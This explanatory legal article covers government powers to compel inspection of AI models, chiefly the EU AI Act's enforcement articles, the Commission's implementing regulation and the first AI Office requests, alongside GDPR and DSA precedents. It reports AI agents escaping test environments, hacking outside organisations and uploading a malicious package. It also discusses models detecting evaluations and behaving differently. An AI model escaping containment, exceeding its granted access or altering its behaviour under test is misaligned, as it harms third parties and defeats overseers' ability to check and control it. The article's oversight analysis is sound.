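# Compelled government inspection of AI systems and the legal objections companies raise

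## What a compelled inspection power is and what there is to inspect

Compelled inspection of AI systems is a government's use of legal power to make an AI company provide information or open its models to official testing. A company that refuses faces a penalty, usually a fine. The power takes two forms: a production power, which makes a company hand over documents, data or answers, and an inspection power, which lets officials examine the company's premises, systems, models or records themselves.

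Governments want such powers because much of what outsiders know about the risks of the most capable models comes from the companies that train them. These companies, called frontier developers, design most of the tests, run them, and decide which results to publish.

Powers aimed specifically at AI models are new. Some of the most far-reaching belong to the European Commission under the EU's AI Act of 2024, which sets rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into many products. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models and gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later it sent its first formal requests for information (written demands for documents or answers), according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Faisal (2026)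 reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that by early December the office was preparing its first formal cases, against those two companies. US lawmakers have also proposed a range of powers, some of which are already law.

Companies can resist a demand on the legal grounds that it is an unlawful search, takes their trade secrets, forces them to speak, puts the model's security at risk, or falls outside the regulator's territorial or subject-matter authority.

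### Seven features of a power

Legislatures give inspection powers many different names, so the names are a poor guide to what an official can do. Seven features are more informative: who holds the power, what triggers it, what it covers, where officials exercise it, what happens to a company that refuses, who must keep the material secret, and which court reviews it.

The European Commission's power to inspect companies that it suspects of running a cartel is much older than any AI law, and it clearly shows all seven. The Commission's competition officials hold the power, and a formal decision stating the subject and purpose of the inspection triggers it. The EU's courts have struck down inspections that the Commission ordered without solid grounds for suspicion. At the company's premises, officials may read and copy business records in any medium and ask staff to explain them. The Commission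 can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for refusing. The officials must keep what they collect secret, and the company can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

Most disputes about inspecting AI companies concern one or two of these features. A company that complains of a fishing expedition is objecting to the trigger and the reach. A company that worries about a rival or a foreign intelligence service obtaining the material is concerned with secrecy, and better storage rules might resolve that concern without narrowing the power. A company with its servers in California and its regulator in Brussels will care about where officials exercise the power and which court it can go to.

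### From a duty to report to a permanent presence

The table lists powers roughly from lightest to heaviest. Several examples come from outside AI, where the heavier powers have a longer history.

| Kind of power | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standing duty to report | Tell the regulator about certain events, unprompted | The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents involving the riskiest general-purpose models |
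| Request for information | Answer a written demand for documents or answers | The AI Office's requests of August 2026 |
| Production order or subpoena | Hand over specified material under an order that a court can enforce | A civil investigative demand from the US Federal Trade Commission |
| Remote access to a model | Let officials run their own tests on the model over a network | The Commission's power under Article 92 of the AI Act |
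| On-site inspection | Admit officials to its premises | The Commission's cartel inspections |
| Examination by an appointed expert | Open itself to an outside specialist, sometimes at its own expense | The "skilled person" reviews that UK financial regulators can order |
| Permanent presence | Make room for inspectors who work there all year | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors at power plants |

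The order is only rough. A broad written request can take up more of a company's time than a one-day visit, and Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, says the AI Office's "Simple request for information" was less simple than its title suggests. An expert who examines one narrow matter may also be less disruptive than a team of officials on site.

Regulators tend to start with milder powers and move to stronger ones when the answers do not satisfy them. Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the AI Office had written to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents.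 The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Remote access is the only entry in the table with no close equivalent in older kinds of inspection. An official can run thousands of tests on a model from another continent without entering the company's premises. How intrusive this is depends on how deep into the model the access goes. It can go very deep, so remote inspection may be more intrusive than it looks.

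### Publication and voluntary testing

People often confuse compelled inspection powers with the legal duty to publish. Under the AI Act, a provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name) must publish a summary of the content it used for training. It must also keep much more detailed technical documentation, which the AI Office can demand. This second duty is an example of confidential disclosure, because the AI Office must keep the material from competitors and the public.

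The best arguments against publication are much weaker against confidential disclosure. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, accepts that publishing details of a proprietary system invites reverse engineering and competitive harm. A regulator under a legal duty of secrecy can examine the same details without those consequences, as courts and competition authorities in Europe already do. Gauci complains that the AI Act does not distinguish publication from confidential disclosure, so a company can stall a regulator just by claiming that something is confidential. Part of that complaint is now out of date, because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) obliges outside experts who test models for the European Commission to keep what they learn confidential, and requires the Commission to assess their security arrangements before appointing them. Leaks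 are still possible, but an objection to confidential disclosure has to be about that risk or about what the regulator itself will do with the material.

A compelled inspection power also differs from a voluntary testing agreement, under which a developer chooses to let a government body test a model. The two kinds of test can look the same from the outside, with the same kind of official typing the same prompts. The events of spring 2026 show the difference.

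In April of that year Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws. It restricted the model to selected technology partners and security companies, and only one public body in Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute, could test it directly. On 11 May the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had offered access to its own cyber-capable model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic but could not yet speculate about access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that Regnier avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had asked for Mythos.

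If the AI Office had asked, Anthropic could lawfully have refused. The Office could not yet enforce anything against either company. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, said requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory" in August. Until then, the EU could only try to persuade companies. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen in May calling for access, and Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a public hearing, citing short notice.

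Around the start of June, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the two sides spent the summer discussing terms. The European side wanted a framework for secure access, as Pisonero Hernández describes it in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the two sides also had to settle how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems once European officials were using its model. On 12 June, during these talks, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5, the newest version, and the company responded by temporarily cutting off every customer. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the order as a sign that allied users can lose a frontier model overnight. The order may also explain some of ENISA's wait, in which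 case the delay reflects less on Anthropic than it first appears to.

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. This came five months after Anthropic's first announcement, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the agency had it within about a week.

The Next Web presents ENISA's testing of Mythos as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work, which seems to give the Act too much credit. The power to demand access belongs to the Commission and its AI Office, and ENISA is a separate agency. Regnier, quoted in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and mentioned no legal demand. The new powers had been in force for five weeks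 by then and may have encouraged cooperation, but the Commission has not said whether they did.

Voluntary access can be quick, as OpenAI's was, but it cannot give the official a say over the terms. The developer chooses who gets access, when, and to which version of the model, and it can withdraw that access. It can also choose an agency it finds less threatening. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, whereas ENISA has no power to fine them under the AI Act. But voluntary access is not always freely given. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary preview of new models for the US government, and the export order to Anthropic came ten days later. A developer that has just seen the government issue such an order may feel it has little choice about the preview.

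### What an AI company has that an inspector might want

The most obvious thing to inspect is the model. Training produces a very large collection of numbers called weights. The weights and the code that runs them are enough to operate a copy of the model. Customers of a closed model never receive the weights. They usually send text to the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel between their software and the company's servers, and receive answers the same way. Researchers call this black-box access because the customer sees only what goes in and what comes out. Deep access is anything beyond that, such as access to the weights, to the model's internal states as it produces an answer, or to training records, source code and staff.

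Black-box access is enough for some purposes. An official who wants to know whether a model will help someone break into a hospital's network can ask it to. If the model refuses, it may lack the ability, it may have been trained to decline, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer, and these look alike from the outside. An examiner who has the weights can run the model without the filter, retrain it slightly so that it stops refusing, and see what it can do. But the weights are numbers, and techniques for working out what they encode are partial at best, so the examiner still cannot read them like a document.

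Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission can ask for APIs, source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during a conversation. It can ask for every level of access the company's employees have.

The training code shows what the company rewarded the model for doing, and the code around the finished model shows which safety filters are running. The training data can reveal copyrighted books, personal information or dangerous technical material. It can also reveal questions from a published test, in which case the model's score on that test means little. System prompts, the standing instructions a company places before the user's input, are short and easy to hand over. They can explain behaviour that is puzzling from outside, but the company can change them overnight.

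None of these shows whether the company did what it said it would do, so an inspector also needs records. The inspector can compare evaluation results, including unpublished ones, with the company's public claims. Usage logs show how people actually use the model, which no laboratory test can, but they are full of customers' private conversations. Virkkunen said the subjects of the AI Office's first requests included security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

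Incident records matter most after something has gone wrong. In September Anthropic published an assessment disclosing that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured evaluations, and that one of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. This is more than many companies would disclose, but it is still the company's own account. An inspector would want the underlying logs, to see when the first alert appeared and how long someone took to act on it.

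Internal messages fill in what formal records omit, such as whether an engineer objected to a release and how managers replied. Staff can explain why a test was dropped or where to find a file that inspectors didn't know to request. Some will come forward without being interviewed, and the AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel for them.

### How a model differs from a factory or a ledger

An AI inspector could take a copy of a model's weights and test it elsewhere, which a food inspector cannot do with a factory. This is very convenient for testing because the copy behaves like the original and making it does not interrupt the company's business. But the copy is also worth about as much as the original to a thief, which is why companies fight hardest over this kind of access.

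Models also change faster than most things that officials inspect. By the time ENISA had Mythos 5, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1, a restricted successor with different safeguards. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* notes that ENISA did not have access to the newer model. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said exactly which configuration ENISA was testing. This matters because a test result applies to one set of weights running with particular instructions, filters and tools, and a change to any of them can change the result. Inspectors can go back and test an earlier model only if the company has kept it.

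Finally, a model may behave differently when officials are testing it. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. Someone at Volkswagen had to write that software, but a language model can detect signs of a test without being programmed to, and its developer may not know how much this affects the results. The Commission can require a company to switch off any logging that would record the officials' tests, so that the company cannot watch them, but the model may still detect that it is being tested.

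## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models

The European Commission is the only authority in the EU that supervises general-purpose AI models. Working mainly through its AI Office, it can demand information from a provider (Article 91 of the AI Act), test the provider's model (Article 92), order changes or a withdrawal (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). The Commission prefers to start with the mildest power, although the law does not always require it to.

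The Commission's powers let it check whether providers meet two sets of duties. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

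The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change those four enforcement articles. It added Articles 75a to 75d, which give the AI Office much stronger inspection powers over AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots rather than the models inside them.

### From dialogue to fines

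The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it sends a request for information. This step is optional, and Article 101 contains no specific fine for declining to take part. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". It expected to hold more of them after 2 August and would use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

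Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider for the documents it has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any further information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect the provider of anything. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they send. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act, can ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its work.

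Testing the model requires more justification. *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model in two situations, and in both it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after the scientific panel has raised a formal alert.

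The technology trade association CCIA Europe (2026) asked the Commission to treat access to a model as a last resort. In a compliance check, the AI Office can seek access only if the documents it has gathered are insufficient. But Article 92 sets no such condition for investigations of systemic risk, so the AI Office could request access to a frontier model without first sending any written questions.

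Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission can then request that a provider take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 54 requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU. If a provider offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

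Article 93 oddly omits Article 55, which contains the main safety duties, from the list of articles the Commission can order a provider to comply with. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only where an evaluation under Article 92 has produced "serious and substantiated concern", so even damning documents do not seem to be enough on their own. They might be enough for a recall, because the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model has no such condition and its use need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court might well read the missing condition into that power, since it would be strange if the heavier measure were easier to order.

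Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules, failing to comply with a request for information or giving a wrong answer, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a measure requested under Article 93. It must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

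Article 101 sets a single maximum fine, so a model provider that refuses to cooperate can be fined as much as one that breaks the safety rules. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusing information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but this appears to be a mistake. The lower figures come from Article 99, which deals with misleading answers in cases about AI systems.

### How deep the access can go

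Article 92 provides for access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but describes that access in little detail. The European Commission set out the details in its implementing regulation. It published a draft in March 2026, took comments until 9 April and adopted the final version on 20 July. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

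To get access, the Commission must adopt a formal decision that specifies the technical means, the components of the model, the conditions and the deadline. The decision can also set minimum standards for speed and capacity. Without them, a provider could comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests.

Article 2 of the regulation lists the forms of access described earlier, from an API up to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". PPC Land reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had called that last phrase inconsistent because each company gives its staff different access. The association wanted to limit the Commission to access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The final text sets a looser limit, requiring access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It also expressly allows the Commission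 to go beyond employee access, which settles CCIA Europe's doubt about whether the draft's list was complete.

CCIA Europe also argued that the list goes beyond what Article 92 allows. In its view, API access should be the normal method and anything deeper needs separate justification. Uuk (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that the list clarifies powers the Commission already had and should prevent long legal battles over access. The wording of Article 92 supports Uuk's reading. Weights are not a "technical means" or a "tool" in the ordinary sense, but neither is source code, which the legislature named as an example. CCIA Europe has a better point about proportionality, because an official who only wants to know whether a chatbot gives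 dangerous advice does not need the weights.

Providers must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. Uuk had asked for an explicit right to test each model both with and without its safety measures, but the Commission did not include it. The rule on constraints may lead to the same result, because a filter that blocks a model's answers impedes a test of what the model can do.

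The Commission can require a provider to disable logging of the Commission's tests, but only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The draft's "disable and remove" became "disable" in the final version, so a provider can leave the logging software in place. Uuk supported the power because a provider that could watch the tests might adapt the model to them. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to drop the power, mainly for security reasons.

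Article 14 covers information that a provider shares with the Commission in real time or close to it. The Commission decides how the information is shared and for how long. CCIA Europe complained that providers could not suggest a safer method, and the final version allows but does not require the Commission to invite suggestions. Receiving continuous data from a running model would be closer to permanent supervision than to an ordinary evaluation. The regulation does not specify when the Commission would want such data.

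### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them after a public call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure, or directly from the scientific panel. CCIA Europe objected to direct appointments from the panel, which also alerts the AI Office to systemic risks. In theory, an expert could issue an alert about a model and then be paid to assess whether it was justified.

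To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months and the expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. Uuk contrasts this test with the rules of the European Medicines Agency, whose experts may not have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. But AI is a much smaller field, and Uuk accepts that a strict rule would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Uuk proposed letting experts come straight from industry until August 2028 and tightening the rules after that.

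The Commission strengthened the rules on experts after the consultation. Experts now have to declare their interests, which the draft did not require. Providers can submit reasoned objections to an expert, as CCIA Europe had asked, and the Commission can end an appointment if the expert's independence or security arrangements fail. A provider's objection is a ground for removal only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. That standard is hard to meet for a company that may know only that a rival once paid the expert. The regulation also sets no waiting period after an evaluation, so an expert could test a company's model and then take a job there. Uuk had asked for a 12-month ban on such moves.

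### Interim measures and the right to reply

The Commission can use all of its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. Under Article 5 of the implementing regulation, it can also order interim measures at that stage, including keeping a model off the market. It can order them only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it finds, on first examination, that the provider appears to have broken the Act.

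CCIA Europe argued that the Commission's power to impose interim measures on models is unlawful. An implementing regulation can only work out the details of powers in the law it implements, and the association said EU law provides for interim measures only for AI systems, not for models. The Commission kept the power. Its best defence is probably Article 93, which already allows it to request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, even when no proceedings are open. But if interim measures do not count as Article 93 requests, it is unclear what happens to a provider that ignores an interim measure, because Article 101 does not mention such measures.

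CCIA Europe also complained that providers have no right to a hearing before an interim measure. However, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 94* reproduces a recital of the Act under which model providers have the procedural rights in the EU's general product-safety enforcement law. Those rights normally include a prior hearing, except in urgent cases. Interim measures are urgent by definition, so providers may rarely benefit from that right.

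As worded, the power to order interim measures ends when proceedings open. Uuk calls this constraint arbitrary, and the reason for it is hard to see. If the Commission discovered an urgent danger halfway through a case, it would have to rely on Article 93.

The Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. The draft set a minimum of 14 days, and CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, or two months in complex cases. The Commission can extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons. The answer may not exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence.

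The provider can also see the Commission's file, but only after receiving the preliminary findings. It gets redacted copies of the documents those findings mention. Unredacted documents go to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has named in advance. They may not pass on what they read, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them. Any of them who joins the provider or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation must tell the Commission.

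These restrictions make a defence harder, since the engineers who understand the model best may not see all the evidence about it. They also protect the same companies from each other, because the file in a case against one developer could contain another's source code or test results. CCIA Europe wanted access to such material restricted even further.

### Premises, staff and other gaps

Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission cannot enter a model provider's premises or question its staff in person. It can demand written answers and access to the model, but the company decides which employees help prepare the answers. In that respect, the Commission's power over frontier models is weaker than its long-standing power over suspected cartels.

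The Digital Omnibus created powers of entry for AI systems rather than models. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. To inspect these systems, it can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations. National police can help if the company obstructs it. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the AI Office must get it first.

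| Power | Over general-purpose AI models | Over AI systems the AI Office supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Enter premises | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Question staff in person | No | Yes, during an inspection |
| See training data | Only as information needed to assess compliance | Full access to the data sets of high-risk systems, where needed |
| See source code | Yes, during an evaluation | High-risk systems only, when other checks have failed |
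| Order a company to keep records | No express power | Yes |
| Impose daily penalties | Mentioned, but with no rules for using them | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |
| Publish its decisions | No duty | Duty to publish |

Based on the table, the AI Office may be able to get into a model provider's offices indirectly, by inspecting a chatbot on site and finding evidence about the model inside it. The Omnibus restricts the use of such evidence to the purposes of the AI Act, which also covers models. But officials have to state the subject and purpose of an inspection, and a court would probably object if the chatbot were only a pretext. Officials also have little to inspect yet, because the main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, an inspection would have to concern something else, such as the Act's banned practices or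 its transparency rules.

National authorities, which supervise most other high-risk systems, have the same rights to training data and source code as the right-hand column lists for the AI Office. The European Commission's text of *Article 74* gives them full access to the training, validation and testing data they need for their work on a high-risk system. They can see the source code only if they make a reasoned request, need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient.

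The Commission has broader power to obtain source code for a general-purpose model than a national authority has for a system such as recruitment software. It must show that it has grounds for an evaluation and that the access suits the evaluation's objectives, but not that the code is indispensable. Its right to training data is less clear than a national authority's, because neither Article 92 nor the list in the implementing regulation mentions such data. The Commission would have to request it as additional information under Article 91 and explain why it was necessary.

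Providers have to keep technical documentation, but none of the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models allows the Commission to order a company to preserve old weights or logs during an investigation. This could become a practical problem because developers often replace their models.

The Commission also lacks a usable power to impose daily penalties. Article 101 and the implementing regulation both refer to "periodic penalty payments", but neither sets out when the Commission can impose them on a model provider or the maximum amount. Uuk pointed this out in April, and the final regulation did not fix it. The gap matters most when a company refuses access, because a daily penalty would give it a reason to comply immediately. A single fine comes only after preliminary findings and a hearing, by which time the model may be out of date.

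Uuk also asked the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations, guarantee enough time for testing, and keep complainants' identities secret. Companies that build products on another firm's model can complain to the AI Office about that firm, but they may fear losing access to the model if they do. The final regulation has no specific rule on any of these points.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026. Virkkunen describes two groups of questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

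One group of questions concerned safety and went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they protect their models, digitally and physically, from theft by people or AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

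The other group concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered the Commission's informal questions. Here the AI Office followed its own sequence of approaching companies informally first and making a formal demand when that failed.

Mätzler reports that the letters of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information", a term that in EU competition law means a request the company may leave unanswered. The company risks a fine only if it answers with wrong or misleading information, and the Commission has to issue a formal decision to make an answer compulsory. The Omnibus uses the term in the same way for AI systems. Under Article 75a, the AI Office must tell the recipient of a simple request that it has "no obligation to provide the information requested".

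Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. The provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with an Article 91 request. As written, these provisions allow the Commission to fine a model provider that refuses a simple request under Article 91.

A company fined for ignoring a request for information would have a weak argument that it had no warning. Article 91 requires the Commission to mention only the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, whereas Article 92 requires it to mention the fines for refusing access. But Article 101 clearly allows fines for not answering. The company would have a stronger argument if the Commission's letter had described answering as voluntary, since EU courts can hold an authority to a precise assurance. Euractiv describes a gentler procedure in which the Commission sends a second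 request if the first goes unanswered, and only then considers a fine. The Commission may intend to proceed this way, and doing so would be safer in court, but none of these articles requires it.

In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises further questions about the number of incidents and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. It is unclear whether these questions were part of the October requests or came later.

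Both companies replied. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open its planned proceedings against them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. This suggests the AI Office had not yet demanded access to either company's models over the incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing.

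The Commission could impose a fine after receiving these replies without testing a model, because Article 101 does not require an evaluation first. In an open letter described in Uuk's newsletter, three advocacy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urge EU leaders to support the Commission in using its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The groups point out that the strictest duties depend largely on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those claims.

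Staffing may limit how far the AI Office can use its powers. In May, Christoph described the unit for models with systemic risk as small and said that outside evaluators who can test a frontier model are even scarcer. Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus has since made the office responsible for many AI systems as well.

Opening proceedings would not give the Commission any new investigative powers, but the Commission would have to close the case with a formal decision if it found no grounds for a fine. The draft allowed it to reopen a closed case "at any time". The final version drops those words and gives a non-exhaustive list of reasons for reopening, such as misleading information or a significant change in the model's risks. The only deadline for finishing a case is the limitation period. The Commission has five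 years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each new request for information restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years.

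## Data protection, online safety, consumer and national AI laws that already allow inspection

Regulators were demanding information from AI companies more than three years before the AI Office could. They used laws covering things AI companies do besides building models, such as handling personal data, running a social network or selling to consumers. China and South Korea also have AI laws with inspection provisions.

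| Law | What officials can obtain | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 58 | Information, personal data, entry to premises | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 67, 69 and 72 | Documents and answers, databases and algorithms, entry to premises | Up to 1% of worldwide turnover, plus daily penalties |
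| UK Online Safety Act | Information, live demonstrations, expert reports, entry and audit | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and prosecution in some cases |
| US civil investigative demand | Documents, written answers, testimony | A court order, then punishment for contempt |
| US "6(b)" order | Written reports | A few hundred dollars a day |
| China's generative AI measures, Article 19 | Explanations of training data and algorithms, technical help | A warning or an order to correct, and suspension of the service in serious cases |
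| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 40 | Documents, entry to offices | None for the refusal itself, but up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring a later corrective order |

### Italy, OpenAI and the fine that did not last

National authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 58 lets an authority order a company to provide any information the authority needs for its tasks. The authority can also audit the company, see all the personal data it holds, and enter its premises to reach "any data processing equipment", subject to national procedural law. It does not have to suspect a violation first. Developers train most large language models partly on text about real people, so authorities can use these powers to inspect training data and perhaps the servers that process it.

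Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used its investigative powers early. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some payment details. The Garante opened an inquiry on its own initiative, and on 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 4 April it asked OpenAI for information about how ChatGPT worked, what the company told people about the use of their data, how it kept out children under 13, and what had happened in the breach. The Garante sent a second request in October.

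According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI told the regulator that it had trained its models on public internet text, licensed data, and material from users and hired trainers, and had excluded websites with large volumes of personal data. It also handed over its data protection impact assessment, an internal analysis of privacy risks first drafted almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. The privacy regulator obtained this account of a frontier developer's training data in about six weeks, but the account was OpenAI's own.

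In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not shown that it chose a legal basis for training before training began, had no proper age checks, and had not reported the breach to the Garante. None of the violations was a refusal to answer questions.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company whose data processing affects several EU countries normally answers to the authority where it has its main EU establishment. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then, and it had sent Ireland only the material on continuing ones. The court found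 no legal basis for distinguishing between ended and continuing violations. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the change occurs before the final decision.

The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. It did not fault the investigation either, and it accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened formal proceedings in January 2024. The Garante was able to investigate, but it lost the right to punish what it found.

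*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary from the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble, argues that the ruling may leave nobody able to punish conduct around the time of a product's launch. The court assumed that Ireland would take over the case, but according to the commentary, it is doubtful that the Irish authority has any power over conduct that ended before the Irish subsidiary existed. Its example is DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because its operators have no EU establishment. If the operators opened one shortly before the first fine, every pending case could collapse. The commentary suggests that the question may need to go to the EU's Court of Justice.

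The Garante got its quickest results from the temporary ban. On 11 April 2023 it agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine demands, and by 28 April OpenAI reported meeting the seven due by the end of the month. At the start of 2025 the Garante restricted DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data, according to Garante Privacy (2026). In July 2026 it fined the US company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000 after another inquiry it had started itself. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, an Italian news agency, reports that the violations included a late impact assessment and weaknesses in the protection of minors.

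### X, Grok and the Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once the European Commission designates such a service, the company must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" it creates, including the spread of illegal content.

The Commission has stronger inspection powers under the Digital Services Act than it has over general-purpose AI models. Article 67 lets it seek information by simple request or by compulsory decision, as in competition law, and ignoring a decision can bring daily penalties (EU Reporter, 2023). Article 69 lets officials enter premises, copy records, and ask staff to explain the company's algorithms. Article 72 lets the Commission order access to "databases and algorithms" and require the company to keep relevant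 documents (reproduced in Prighter, *Monitoring actions*, 2025).

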